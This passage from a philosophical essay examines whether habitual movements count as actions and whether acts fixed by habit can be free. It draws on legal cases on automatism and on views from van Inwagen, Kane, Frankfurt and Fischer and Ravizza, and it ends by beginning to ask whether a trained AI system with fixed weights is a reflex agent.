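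When someone takes a wrong turn out of habit, whether she has intervention control (the ability to stop or correct what she is doing) depends on how strictly we define it. She can turn back as soon as she notices the mistake, but until then she has no reason to. If control required her to notice the mistake, no unnoticed slip would be an action, and neither would most successful habits, since people rarely notice those either. It is better to require only that she could have stopped if she had noticed. By that standard, the wrong turn is something she does.

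Some slips happen too quickly for the agent to stop them. Pollard mentions that his partner sometimes called him by her former partner's name. Once she had begun to say the name, she could probably correct it but not hold it back. Yet she was certainly speaking to him, and the wrong name was part of what she said.

Davidson's later essay "Agency" (1971) handles such cases well by arguing that someone is the agent of an event if they did it intentionally under at least one description. In one of his examples, a man deliberately spills the contents of his cup, believing it holds tea when it holds coffee. He does not intend to spill coffee, but spilling the coffee is his action because it is the same event as spilling the contents of his cup, which he does intend. Similarly, the woman intended to drive home, and in carrying out that intention she drove to the wrong house. The turn at the junction,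 whatever caused it, was part of a journey she had chosen to make. A slip can therefore be an action even if the agent had no time to stop it.

### The next breath

Breathing creates the opposite problem because it is repeated, automatic and open to intervention, so an ordinary breath seems to be a habitual action on Pollard's definition. Pollard considers adding a fourth condition, that a habit must be learned, which would exclude the heartbeat, digestion and blinking. He decides against it because he thinks people lack the necessary control over these processes anyway. That is plausible for the heartbeat and digestion, but people can hold off a blink, and they can hold their breath for longer.

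Pollard could reply that people control only when they breathe, not whether they do. This is true over ten minutes, but not for a single breath, which most people could easily postpone. He could also accept the result, since if two people are hiding from a burglar and one breathes noisily, the other may well resent it.

That resentment is fair, but it may be about a failure to stop something. If you watch a glass roll off a table when you could have caught it, you may be to blame for letting it fall, but the rolling was not your action. So a person can be answerable for a movement because they could have stopped it, even if the movement is not something they do.

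If habits must be learned, breathing is not a habit, but it could still be an action, since unlearned movements can be actions too. A more useful difference is that turning the steering wheel is a step in driving home, whereas the driver breathes whatever she is trying to do. When a swimmer times each breath to fit between strokes, breathing becomes part of swimming, so it is natural to call it something the swimmer does.

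### Can people act from habit for a reason?

Habitual acts may have reasons if a habitual movement counts as an action because it is part of something larger that the agent is trying to do. Pollard, however, holds that people who act from habit often act rationally without acting for a reason, and that philosophers deny this because they take deliberate action as their only model. *Can Virtuous Actions be Both Habitual and Rational?* (Pollard, 2003) applies this idea to morality, starting from the observation that virtuous actions seem to be both. For example, an honest shopkeeper gives the right change without considering the alternative.

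Kalis and Ometto disagree with Pollard's conclusion. They argue that a substantial share of habitual behaviour is both intentional and done for reasons. Like Pollard, they think the puzzle comes from a theory, but they trace it to Davidson's assumption that a reason must be a cause.

Some philosophers try to keep that assumption by proposing that unconscious beliefs and desires cause habitual acts. Kalis and Ometto first ask what justifies assuming that such states exist in exactly the cases where the theory needs them. Outcome devaluation offers a partial answer. If a runner who no longer wants to run stops reaching for her shoes at nine o'clock, the desire was probably making a difference, even if she never thought about it. But the same test counts against the proposal when the habit continues, as when she reaches for her shoes the day after injuring her knee.

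Their second objection uses an example from Davidson. A climber is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight. He knows that loosening his grip would achieve this, and the thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen. His desire and belief caused the movement and would have justified it in his eyes, but his letting go was not an action. Davidson first proposed that reasons must cause an action through a course of practical reasoning. Someone who acts from habit does no such reasoning, so a causal theorist can't use this requirement to exclude the climber's case and also explain habits by unconscious causes. Other solutions may exist, and Kalis and Ometto do not try to rule them all out.

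Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) defines intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why are you doing that?" applies. In this sense, the answer gives the agent's purpose rather than a cause the agent has discovered by observation. A driver asked why she is signalling left on her usual route can answer, "I'm going home." This can be correct even if she hasn't thought about home since leaving work. If she has moved house and turns towards her old home out of habit, she might give the same answer and realise midway that she lives somewhere else. Most people asked why they are breathing would have no purpose to give, and a patient asked why their leg just kicked would name a cause, the doctor's hammer.

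Anscombe's question therefore classifies breathing and slips better than intervention control does, but people can invent answers to it. Kalis and Ometto report the philosopher Michael Brownstein's suggestion that explanations of habitual behaviour are typically rationalisations after the fact. A cinema-goer halfway through a box of stale popcorn might say that they were enjoying it, when they were eating mainly because of the setting. Pollard's account still gives a reason to say that the person is eating the popcorn, and not just that their hand is moving, because they could put the box down.

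### "Either conscious or habitual"

Criminal courts also need to distinguish what people do from what happens to them, since they generally punish people only for the former. The American Law Institute published the Model Penal Code in 1962 as a pattern for state legislatures in the United States. Under section 2.01, nobody is guilty of an offence unless their conduct includes a voluntary act or a failure to do something they were physically able to do. Four kinds of behaviour do not count as voluntary acts:

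- a reflex or convulsion;
- a bodily movement during unconsciousness or sleep;
- conduct during hypnosis or resulting from hypnotic suggestion;
- any other bodily movement that is not a product of the actor's effort or determination, "either conscious or habitual".

The last three words separate habits from reflexes. A driver who changes lanes by habit and hits a cyclist can't escape liability by proving that they gave the manoeuvre no thought. But the section does not explain how effort can be habitual. Pollard would find the phrase odd, since he thinks people act from habit without trying. The drafters also did not specify how to classify a learned response that is as fast and as hard to stop as a reflex.

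### A driver, a blackout and a swarm of bees

In the English case *Hill v Baxter* (1958), a man drove across a junction, ignored a halt sign and hit another car. According to LawTeacher's *Hill v Baxter* (2021), Baxter claimed to remember nothing from early in the journey until just after the collision, and argued that a sudden illness had overcome him. The magistrates accepted that he had been unconscious and dismissed the charges. The prosecutor appealed, pointing out that Baxter had driven skilfully shortly before.

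The appeal judges agreed that a person in the driver's seat might not be "driving at all". Lord Goddard gave the examples of a stroke and an epileptic fit. The judges also discussed an example from an earlier case, in which a swarm of bees attacks a driver and makes the car impossible to control. But Baxter had produced no medical evidence of an illness, and a gap in his memory did not prove that he had lost control. He might have fallen asleep, in which case he was at fault for driving on when he felt drowsy. The judges sent the case back with a direction to convict.

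This defence, known as automatism, requires the accused to have totally lost control of their body through no fault of their own. The Law Commission's *Criminal Liability* (2013), a summary by the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, still uses the example of the bees to explain it. According to a law report in The Independent, the Court of Appeal ruled in 1993 that "driving without awareness", a trance-like state in which drivers keep some control, can't support the defence. The woman who drove to her old house could not have used it if she had hit someone on the way.

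### A finger on the trigger

In 1965 Robert Ryan robbed a service station in New South Wales with a sawn-off rifle. He was pointing the rifle at the attendant with one hand and trying to tie him up with the other when the attendant moved suddenly. The rifle went off and killed the attendant. Ryan said he had pressed the trigger without meaning to. A jury convicted him of murder. Because he had killed during an armed robbery, the prosecution did not have to prove that he intended to kill, so much depended on whether the shot was a voluntary act.

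The High Court of Australia upheld the conviction in *Ryan v The Queen* (1967), but the judges gave different reasons, which the court later set out in *Murray v The Queen* (2002), a case about a similar shooting. Chief Justice Barwick accepted that Ryan might have pressed the trigger in a "reflex, convulsive movement", but thought a jury could treat pointing the loaded rifle as the act that caused the death. Justices Taylor and Owen held that pressing the trigger was inseparable from the rest of what Ryan did, which included loading and cocking the rifle, leaving the safety catch off and keeping a finger on the trigger. Justice Windeyer refused to call the trigger press a reflex. He thought Ryan's mind had worked quickly and impulsively, and that a man who aims a loaded rifle at someone can expect to fire if startled.

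The disagreement is partly about how much to include in an act. In *Murray*, Justices Gummow and Hayne warned that the more narrowly one describes a movement, the harder it becomes to find a decision behind it. Few people decide to bend a finger, but they do decide to threaten someone with a gun. This resembles Davidson's light switch example, except that flipping the switch and alerting the prowler were the same event. Loading a rifle and pressing its trigger are separate events, so grouping them together does not show that pressing the trigger was voluntary.

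If we describe the act broadly enough, we could also convict the driver attacked by bees, because he chose to get into the car and drive. Ryan differs from the driver because he created the danger and could foresee how it might end. That is a good reason to trace the death to his earlier choices and hold him responsible for it, but it does little to support the claim that he pressed the trigger voluntarily.

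Gummow and Hayne also observed that someone may load a weapon without thinking because they have done it many times, and that a trained marksman may fire at a threat as soon as he perceives it. They did not regard either act as unwilled. In the same case, Justice Gaudron thought a jury should decide whether a reflex press of the trigger was willed. The court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had misdirected the jury about the burden of proof.

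### The veteran's defence

The marksman's training makes him faster, but in *State v. Utter* (1971), the Court of Appeals of Washington considered the argument that training had left a man unable to stop. Claude Utter, a combat infantryman in the Second World War, shared an apartment with his son. One day, when Utter had been drinking wine and whiskey since the morning, someone heard the son say, "Dad, don't." Shortly afterwards the son collapsed in the hallway with a stab wound in his chest. He said that his father had stabbed him, and then died. Utter testified that he remembered nothing between drinking with a friend and finding himself in jail.

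Utter's lawyers argued that jungle warfare training had left him with a conditioned response, which a psychiatrist defined as activity so rapid and uniform that it is an automatic response to a stimulus. Utter testified that he had reacted violently twice in the 1950s when people approached him unexpectedly from behind. The trial judge told the jury to ignore this evidence, treating it as a form of insanity defence that the state did not recognise. The jury convicted Utter of manslaughter, and he appealed.

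The appeal judges thought that the trial judge had mistaken Utter's argument for a claim that mental illness excused his act. Utter was claiming that there had been no act, because the movements were learned physical reactions that did not involve his mind. The judges accepted that an act requires some exercise of the will, and quoted a textbook's remark that "a spasm is not an act". They held that a jury should hear such a defence if there is substantial evidence for it. In Utter's case there was none, because nobody knew what had happened in the room or whether anything had triggered the response. They upheld the conviction.

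The ruling suggests that a learned response, like a reflex, can fail to count as an action. The judges didn't reject the defence on the ground that Utter had acquired his response through training. But *Utter* is weaker authority for this than it first appears, because the judges relied on cases of unconsciousness, such as sleepwalking, to explain why a person might not be acting. A person can be conscious during a conditioned response, just as during a knee-jerk, so the judges left it unclear whether a veteran who was conscious throughout could use the defence.

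The facts also make it doubtful that Utter's response was like a reflex. A knee-jerk follows nearly every well-placed tap, but Utter described only two violent reactions in more than twenty years since the war, during which many people must have come up behind him. A better-documented case would depend on intervention control, that is, on whether a veteran who has begun to strike can stop when he recognises his son. The marksman presumably holds his fire when the figure in the doorway turns out to be a friend. If the veteran can't stop even when he has time to recognise the person, his response is closer to a reflex, although he learned it.

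### Where the law's reasons differ

Judges and philosophers draw the line for some of the same reasons. The judges in *Utter* quoted an older opinion that blame requires the will to have a choice "either to do or to avoid" the deed. This is close to Pollard's view that people are responsible for behaviour they can do something about. Both views can also treat a habit as the person's own behaviour without first finding a conscious decision.

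But courts must also decide who has to prove what and reach a verdict even when control was partial. They consider whether the accused is to blame for having lost control. In *Utter*, the judges said that a person who becomes unconscious through drink does not have a complete defence. A philosopher could agree that such a person deserves punishment and still deny that the person did anything while unconscious.

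English law adds a distinction that has little to do with agency. As the Law Commission explains, courts class a loss of control as insanity if its cause was internal, such as an illness, and as automatism if its cause was external, such as a blow to the head. A diabetic who takes insulin as prescribed and loses all control when their blood sugar falls can go free. A diabetic who loses control because they missed their insulin through no fault of their own is legally insane, and a Crown Court judge can order supervision or detention in hospital. Neither person could have stopped what their body was doing, so on Pollard's account neither acted.

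## Can an action be free when habit leaves only one option?

Imagine a cashier who has worked at the same till for twenty years. Customers sometimes overpay, for instance when two £20 notes stick together. In her first months she felt tempted to keep the extra money, but she always returned it. Now she returns it without thinking and could not bring herself to keep it.

Returning the note is her own action, because it is part of serving the customer and she would put the money in the charity box instead if the customer asked. It is less clear whether she returns it freely. Some philosophers think an action can't be up to someone who has no alternative. Others think a person who is too honest to steal can still return the money freely.

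This disagreement belongs to an older debate about determinism, the view that at any time only one future is possible. Incompatibilists think determinism would rule out freedom, while compatibilists think people could be free even if it were true. The cashier's case is difficult for incompatibilists because her habit seems to leave her no alternatives even if determinism is false.

### Four criteria for free action

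Müller and Briegel lean towards incompatibilism, though they argue only that free action is possible in a world with an open future. They contrast free action with mere behaviour, such as a knee-jerk or a blink. Free actions need not be important or even intentional, and they include wiggling one's toes during a boring meeting. They propose four criteria:

- **Causal influence.** The agent makes a difference to what happens, as even a thermostat does.
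- **Non-rigidity.** The agent has the capacity to respond in more than one way to the same situation.
- **Flexibility and adaptivity.** The agent can vary its behaviour to get round an obstacle, and it learns from the results over time. A lottery machine is not rigid, but it fails this test because its output is erratic.
- **Sensibility.** The flexibility and learning make sense for the agent itself. For example, a hungry cat tries various ways of finding food and gradually learns where the mice live.

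They admit that "sensible" is vague, especially for machines, whose needs are hard to identify, so they offer a sufficient condition instead of a full definition. An agent that meets the first three criteria is free if it acts on its own considerations and develops them meaningfully over time.

The cashier seems to fail the test of non-rigidity, a problem Müller and Briegel recognise. An agent with a firm character who always did the right thing would also behave rigidly, yet people often consider such an agent morally ideal. Müller and Briegel answer that a free agent needs the capacity for non-rigid behaviour but need not always use it. They also distinguish a built-in reflex from acquired rigidity, which the agent develops by learning from actions that were not rigid.

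### How learning closes an option

Müller and Briegel model a free agent using projective simulation, the random walk through memory that the defender used in the invasion game. They illustrate it with a cat that may or may not jump onto a desk, and the same network can represent the cashier.

Seeing the extra note reminds her that the money isn't hers. She then returns it with probability *p*; otherwise, she thinks of the customer missing it. After that thought, she again returns the note with probability *p*; otherwise, she thinks that nobody would notice. She then keeps the note with probability 1 − *p*; otherwise, she goes back to thinking that the money isn't hers.

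To keep the note on the first pass, she has to pass up two chances to return it and then decide to keep it, which has a probability of (1 − *p*)<sup>3</sup>. She goes round again with probability *p*(1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup>. The overall chance is therefore:

chance of keeping the note = (1 − *p*)<sup>3</sup> / (1 − *p*(1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup>)

| *p* | Chance of keeping the note |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 7 |
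| 0.9 | About 1 in 991 |
| 0.99 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 | None |

If her honesty has brought good results, such as grateful customers, learning raises *p*. Müller and Briegel say that their model can develop almost deterministic reactions in this way, which they compare to strong habits or a firm character. In earlier work, they also allowed that learning could leave exactly one response, and suggested that being morally good may mean reacting like this in many difficult situations.

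On this account, the cashier's freedom does not depend on whether her chance of stealing is one in a million or zero, because she can still act flexibly in other situations and her honesty developed when she could have acted either honestly or dishonestly. It would be strange if such a small difference in probability determined whether she was free.

A fixed response also avoids a well-known objection to incompatibilism. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen imagines a woman who has to choose between lying and telling the truth. If we could replay the moment a hundred times and she lied in some of the replays, her choice would look like chance. Müller and Briegel reply that she goes through different considerations in each replay, and that these explain why she acted as she did. The objection does not arise for the experienced cashier, because he would give the customer the money back in every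 replay.

Their criteria are better at identifying free agents than free actions. A patient whose knee jerks is a free agent too, so the capacity to be flexible elsewhere doesn't show that a particular response is free. Learning the response isn't enough either. Wolpaw's monkeys started with responses that varied and learned from rewards to produce a larger stretch reflex, but it was still a reflex. The cashier differs from the monkeys mainly in that she acts on considerations, such as whose money it is, so the criterion of sensibility does the most to distinguish her action from a reflex.

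Briegel and Müller (2025) expand the model in their book *Projective Simulation in Action*. They examine how a physical system could carry out projective simulation and how quantum mechanics could extend it, and they describe agents as embodied things that persist over time and have active powers. According to Schmidtke (2025), in *Can a quantum system have agency?*, they regard quantum indeterminism as key to genuine agency. This gives their view a more detailed physical basis, but it concerns whether agents can exist at all. Even in an indeterministic world, the cashier could have only one option at the till.

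### Is the will only rarely free?

Van Inwagen drew a much harsher conclusion in 1989. Fischer and Ravizza (1992) set out his argument in *When the Will Is Free*. It relies on a rule of inference: if someone has no choice about one fact, and no choice about whether that fact leads to another, they have no choice about the other fact either. Applied to the cashier, the argument runs:

1. She has no choice now about the fact that she considers keeping the note morally indefensible.
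2. She has no choice about the fact that, if she considers it indefensible, she will not do it.
3. Therefore she has no choice about not keeping the note.

Van Inwagen extended this reasoning to people who strongly want to do something and have no desire to do otherwise, and to people who do the obvious thing without reflection. These cases cover most of life, including most habits. He concluded that people can do otherwise only when they choose between equally attractive options, between duty and inclination, or between values they can't compare. By this reasoning, the cashier was free in her first months, when the money tempted her, and became less free as she became more reliable.

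Fischer and Ravizza accept the rule for the sake of argument but reject the second premise. They grant that nobody can act without some desire to do so. It doesn't follow that a person who lacks the desire can't act, because that person may be able to acquire it. Similarly, nobody can sit and stand at the same time, but someone who is sitting can usually stand up.

Van Inwagen's example was a man who badly wants to take a call and has no reason to let the phone ring. Fischer and Ravizza point out that the man could start to worry whether he is free, and let the phone ring five times to prove that he is. They add that people sometimes do wrong precisely because it is wrong. Augustine recalled stealing pears as a boy for the thrill of it, and Raskolnikov, in Dostoevsky's *Crime and Punishment*, murders an old woman to find out whether he dares.

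This reply works for most habits, since a driver who always takes the same route home could take another just to make a point. But Fischer and Ravizza accept that some acts are "unwillable", meaning that a particular person can't bring themselves to choose them. One of their examples comes from Dennett, who said he could not torture innocent people for a small sum of money. The cashier is like Dennett, because she can't bring herself to want the money enough to take it. If freedom requires an alternative at the time, she is not free, even though most people acting from habit are.

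### Fault without a present alternative

In *Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, van Inwagen (2025) recalls that philosophers in the 1960s generally defined acting freely as acting when one could have done otherwise. By that definition, the cashier does not act freely. Because philosophers no longer agree on what "free will" means, van Inwagen now recommends dropping the phrase and asking instead what people are able to do and what is their fault.

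He argues that a bad outcome is someone's fault only if they should have acted differently. Saying that someone should do something is giving them advice, and advice is right only if the person can follow it. So a bad outcome is a person's fault only if they were able, at some point, to act differently.

This argument does not count against the cashier. She should return the note and is able to, so the advice is right and she follows it. Under this argument, a person must have had an alternative only if they did wrong. A colleague who has pocketed money for so long that he can no longer resist would be at fault only if he could have acted differently earlier. Van Inwagen allows that the occasions when he could have done so may be far in the past, as when a long series of acts in adolescence leaves a person unable to resist certain temptations.

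### Choices that form a character

Robert Kane, another incompatibilist, uses earlier choices to explain how an act can be free when the person has no alternative at the time. In *Libertarianism*, Kane (2009) says that people often act "of our own free will" in the sense of a will they have already formed. They need not have been able to do otherwise each time, but they must have been able to in some of the earlier acts that formed their present character. Kane calls these earlier acts self-forming actions.

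This follows from Kane's idea of ultimate responsibility. As van Inwagen reports it, a person who is ultimately responsible for an act must also be responsible, to some degree, for anything that was a sufficient reason for it. The cashier's honesty is sufficient to make her return the note, so she is ultimately responsible for returning it only if she is partly responsible for being honest. Suppose that at nineteen, with her rent overdue, she was torn between keeping a note and giving it back, and nothing determined which she would do. On Kane's view, her act today can be free because of that decision and others like it.

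In *Self made*, Cushing (2017) notes that Kane agrees with Dennett about Martin Luther, the Protestant reformer who supposedly said, "Here I stand; I can do no other." An action can be free even when a person's character determines it, provided that they helped to form that character.

Dennett has questioned whether Kane can coherently separate self-forming actions from actions that a formed character determines. In *Self-Forming Actions, Snap Decisions, and Indeterminism*, Campbell (2017) replies that Dennett's arguments depend on highly controversial assumptions, though he raises his own problem for Kane. It is also hard in practice to tell which decisions formed someone's character. Müller and Briegel observe, in discussing determinism, that when we look back we find only the possibility that came about. The cashier may remember feeling torn, but she can't tell from memory whether both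 outcomes were really possible. If Kane is right, she could be mistaken about whether she acts freely even if she knows exactly why she returns the money.

### The power to wait a moment

Helen Steward holds that an agent must have alternatives at the time of acting, and that having had them in the past is not enough. In *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), she argues that action itself is incompatible with determinism, for animals as well as people. On her view, to act is to settle something that was open until then, such as whether one's arm will move. If earlier events had already settled it, the agent would have nothing left to do.

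Steward requires only that the cashier be able to refrain from returning the note at that moment, not that she be able to steal it. Müller and Briegel credit Steward and others with a similar point, that the immediate alternative to an action is usually to go on considering rather than to do the opposite. In the cashier's network, if she does not return the note straight away, she has another thought and may return it a moment later.

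The phrase "only one option" is therefore ambiguous. The cashier has only one option about who ends up with the money, but she can still vary when she hands it over, which hand she uses and whether she checks the amount first. On Steward's view, she is acting as long as some such detail is left for her to settle, and she would not be acting if habit fixed every detail of the movement in advance, including its timing.

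Fischer has called such slight alternatives "flickers of freedom" and doubts that they can make anyone morally responsible. His objection is fair if the question is why the cashier deserves credit, since being able to pause for a second does not make her more honest. It is weaker against Steward's claim about action, because the ability to pause helps distinguish the cashier's movement from a knee-jerk reflex.

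### "I can do no other"

Compatibilists can more easily accept that an act from fixed habit is free, since they already think that a person can be free when only one outcome is possible. In *Elbow Room*, Dennett argued that when Luther said he could do no other, he was taking full responsibility for his stand, not making an excuse, even though his conscience left him no choice. In a passage that Fischer and Ravizza quote, Dennett explains that he cannot do otherwise in such cases "because I see so clearly what the situation is" and because he is sane, when he would have to be mad to act differently.

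Fischer and Ravizza object that being able to do something crazy is different from doing it. Someone who is able to eat too much is not therefore a glutton, and a sane person might likewise be able to punch a neighbour for no reason. They are right that sanity alone doesn't remove the ability. But this doesn't refute Dennett's main point, because some people do lack the ability, and it still matters why. The cashier can't keep the note because her judgement is working well. Someone who can't stop stealing may be just as limited, but the reason is that their judgement no longer controls what they do.

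Harry Frankfurt had argued more directly in 1969 that someone can be responsible for an act without having had an alternative. Van Inwagen illustrates the idea with a character called Nellie the Nefarious Neurosurgeon. Suppose Nellie wants the customer to get the money back and will alter the cashier's brain if the cashier decides to keep it. The cashier returns the money without wavering, so Nellie never intervenes. The cashier could not have kept the money, but she seems to deserve as much credit as she would if Nellie did not exist.

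Such cases suggest that responsibility doesn't always require an alternative. But Nellie removes the alternative without influencing what happens, whereas the cashier's habit both removes the alternative and produces the act. We still need to know whether an act that habit produces is free.

Frankfurt addressed this in his later work on what he called volitional necessity. He described a mother who decides it would be best to give up her child for adoption, but when the time comes, she can't. Nothing outside her prevents her, and she has not reconsidered her decision. She can't do it because she cares so much about the child. An addict who hates his addiction may also be unable to act otherwise, but he experiences the craving as a force that defeats him. A person under volitional necessity does not want to overcome the constraint, because it comes from what they care about most.

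On Frankfurt's view, the cashier's inability to keep the money does not make her less free if it comes from caring about honesty and she would not want to lose it. Her habit alone does not establish this, because a habit can continue after its motive has gone, as the experiments with rats and with stale popcorn showed. If she stopped caring about honesty but still gave back the money automatically, only the habit would control her, and Frankfurt's reason for calling her free would no longer apply.

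Caring about something does not guarantee freedom either. A man who washes his hands compulsively might wholeheartedly approve of the washing and never want to lose the urge. To explain why he is still unfree, we need to ask how his behaviour would change if his reasons did.

### A cashier, a hand-washer and a knee

Fischer and Ravizza turned reasons-responsiveness into such a test in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). The process that produced an act must allow the agent to recognise an intelligible pattern of reasons, including moral ones, and to act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise in at least one possible situation. The process must also be the agent's own. They call this guidance control, and argue that it is the kind of control moral responsibility requires. Because guidance control depends on what would happen if the reasons were different, a person can have it without being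 able to do otherwise in the actual situation.

The cashier passes easily. Her habit leaves her only one response to an ordinary overpayment, but she would respond differently if she had a good reason to. If the customer said the second note was a tip, she would keep it. If the police had asked shops to hold on to forged notes and this one looked forged, she would put it aside. She can also tell these reasons from bad ones, such as the fact that nobody is watching.

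These examples may be too easy, because keeping a tip is not stealing. In a harder test, a kidnapper threatens to hurt a child unless she steals £20. If she would take the money to save the child, her honesty responds to reasons, even reasons to steal. If she would hand the note back in horror at what she was doing, her honesty would be closer to a compulsion.

A man might wash his hands until they bleed, even though he knows they are clean and agrees with his doctor that he should stop. He recognises the reasons, but they rarely change what he does. Yet he might stop if the building caught fire. Fischer and Ravizza require only one possible situation in which the process responds, so he would apparently pass their test too. The philosopher Alfred Mele raised this objection using a man so afraid of going outside that only something like a fire would get him out of his house.

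Fischer and Ravizza can reply that an emergency sets off a different process from the usual one, so it doesn't show that the compulsion itself responds to reasons. But they would need a way to tell when one process has replaced another. It seems simpler to say that responsiveness comes in degrees. The cashier adjusts to ordinary reasons, such as a remark from a customer, while the hand-washer adjusts only to extreme ones. He therefore has much less control than she does, though he may have some.

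The knee-jerk reflex does not respond to reasons. A patient may want to keep the leg still and have an excellent reason to, such as a large reward, but the leg kicks anyway because the pathway through the spinal cord carries information only about the stretched muscle.

All three have only one response available in their situation. If we judge them differently, the number of options can't be the reason. An incompatibilist such as Kane would say the difference lies in the past, because the cashier chose to become what she is and the hand-washer did not. To test this, we need to consider how far a person is responsible for acquiring a habit.

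### Aristotle's stone

In Book III, chapter 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that people become unjust by cheating and self-indulgent by spending their time drinking, because repeated activity produces the corresponding character. He thinks only a thoroughly senseless person could fail to know this. Once someone has become unjust, they can't stop being unjust just by wishing to, any more than a sick person can get well by wishing. But a man who fell ill because he ignored his doctors may have brought the illness on himself. Similarly, someone who has thrown a stone can't call it back, though it was up to them whether to throw it.

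Aristotle adds that people control their actions from beginning to end, but only the beginning of their states of character. The cashier was in control when she returned the first few notes, and each return made the next one easier. Her dishonest colleague formed the opposite habit in the same way, so Aristotle would hold him responsible even if he can no longer resist it.

This is an early form of tracing, which is most convincing when one choice creates an obvious risk. Van Inwagen describes an ambulance driver who repeats an address correctly over the radio and then speeds to a different one, so the patient dies. A doctor testifies that the driver, who had taken methamphetamine, could not have remembered a new address for more than two minutes. The driver was probably unable to go to the right place, but he still seems responsible because he took the drug voluntarily and knew how it affected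 him.

Habits rarely begin with such a clear choice. In "The Trouble with Tracing" (2005), Manuel Vargas argues that people often could not have foreseen what their habits would lead to. In one of his cases, a teenager named Jeff deliberately makes himself into a jerk because he thinks it will make him popular with girls. Years later, as a manager, he has to lay off some employees and does it rudely and without sympathy. He seems to be to blame, but no fifteen-year-old could reasonably have foreseen that trying to be cool would lead to this.

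Fischer and Neal Tognazzini replied in 2009 that Jeff did not need to foresee the details. He could have foreseen that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat some people badly, and the employees are among those people. This reply helps more with Jeff, who deliberately became a jerk, than with habits that form without any decision. Someone may pick up the habit of interrupting people in a noisy family, for example, and notice it only when a colleague complains.

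Vargas's objection is most serious for views that appeal to past choices to make up for a lack of present control. If the cashier can still respond to reasons when she handles the money, her act may be free even if she had no idea at nineteen what she would become. Blaming the colleague who can't resist stealing depends much more on tracing, because without an earlier choice there may be nothing to blame him for.

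### Honesty that other people instilled

So far the cashier has trained herself. Suppose instead that her parents drilled her in honesty from early childhood, and she has never felt tempted by a customer's money. Fischer and Ravizza use a similar case against van Inwagen. In their case, Betty grows up in a small town and absorbs a mild patriotism without ever having to choose it over anything else. On her first trip abroad, a foreign agent mistakes her for a soldier who wants to sell secrets. She refuses almost immediately, because she thinks treason is indefensible.

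Van Inwagen's 1989 view seems to imply that Betty is not responsible for refusing, because on that view she could not have accepted, and no earlier conflict made her patriotic. Fischer and Ravizza think this clashes with how people hold one another responsible. Van Inwagen could answer that Betty must have faced many small conflicts that she has forgotten. But then such conflicts would be common, and he could no longer say that people are rarely free.

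Kane faces a similar problem with people who have never been torn. Bertrand and Mulder argue that his theory can't accommodate a person who has never done wrong but has made morally significant decisions. Kane could respond by distinguishing, as he does in *Dimensions of Responsibility* (2019), between being responsible for expressing your will in what you do and being responsible for having that will. The cashier with the strict parents would be responsible for expressing her will when she returns the money, since nobody forces her. She would be responsible for having that will only if she had helped to make herself honest.

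Many compatibilists do not require this second kind of responsibility. According to the essay *Luck Swallows Everything*, they hold that it doesn't matter if upbringing, genes and chance entirely determined a person's character, as long as the person can choose between genuine options according to what they want or think best. The essay adds that even dogs are free agents on this view, so compatibilists have to say what else moral responsibility requires.

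How a person acquired a habit is harder to dismiss as irrelevant when someone else instilled it by force or trickery. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Mele imagines brainwashers who secretly give a relaxed philosophy professor the values of her hard-working colleague. The two women now have the same motives, but only the colleague developed them herself. Similarly, a shop owner might have a thief's brain altered overnight so that she wakes up as honest as the cashier. The thief and the cashier would then both return the note, respond to the same reasons and be equally unable to steal.

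Frankfurt is willing to call both free if each fully identifies with her honesty, whatever its origin. Fischer and Ravizza disagree, because they require the process to be the agent's own. A person makes it her own by coming to see herself as the source of what she does and as a fair target for praise and blame. Ordinary upbringing can lead a child to see herself this way, but the former thief has had no chance to do so with her new motives.

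Upbringing and brainwashing also differ in what they do to a person's judgement. Parents usually give reasons, and a growing child can question them, compare them with what other families do and sometimes reject them. Altering the thief's brain bypasses her judgement and replaces values she already had. But parents also shape children who are too young to judge anything. Aristotle thought that the habits people form in early youth make all the difference, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that people are responsible for their own characters.

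No one can choose every influence that formed her, just as no learner can learn its whole mechanism. A more reasonable condition is that she can now examine the habit and would change her behaviour if she found good reason to. The cashier can meet this condition whether she trained herself or learned honesty from her parents. The altered thief may not meet it on her first morning, because the alteration may also have determined what she counts as a good reason. She might meet it after some years of living with her new values and testing them against her experience.

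### What would make the cashier free?

For each view, the table gives the condition under which the cashier returns the note freely, or is at least responsible for returning it.

| View | Allows it if | Denies it if |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Briegel | She learned the response from flexible behaviour and acts on her own considerations | The response is a built-in reflex |
| Van Inwagen (1989) | She could have kept the note | She could not have, though an earlier choice may make her responsible |
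| Kane | Earlier undetermined choices helped to form her honesty | She had no part in forming it |
| Steward | She can still refrain at that moment | Earlier events have settled every detail |
| Dennett | She can't steal because she sees clearly what to do | Her judgement has lost control |
| Frankfurt | The inability comes from what she cares about | She would rather be rid of it |
| Fischer and Ravizza | The process responds to reasons and is her own | It ignores reasons, or others implanted it and she has not made it her own |

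Only van Inwagen's view rules out a free act whenever the person can't do otherwise. This is a serious problem for the view, because it implies that people become less free as they become more trustworthy. The other incompatibilists avoid this implication by looking for alternatives in the cashier's past or in the timing of her movements. These alternatives may matter for other reasons, but they don't explain how she differs from the hand-washer, who can also wait a moment before turning on the tap and may have begun washing by choice. He can no longer stop for an ordinary good reason, while the cashier still can, such as when a customer tells her to keep the change.

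## Is a trained AI system that has stopped learning a reflex agent?

Developers train a neural network by adjusting its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its units influence one another, until its outputs score well. They usually stop adjusting the weights before releasing the network. As Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, praising a chatbot during a conversation does not change its weights. The network learned its responses, as a learning agent does, but after training it processes every input with the same weights, much as a thermostat applies the same rule to every temperature reading.

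By the textbook definition, a simple reflex agent uses only its current input, so a system with fixed weights is not necessarily one. A network that picks each move in a board game from the present position fits this definition, however long its training took, but a network that also receives a record of what it has done and what happened next does not. Whether either network is an agent in the philosophical sense is a separate question.

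### Would it adapt if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

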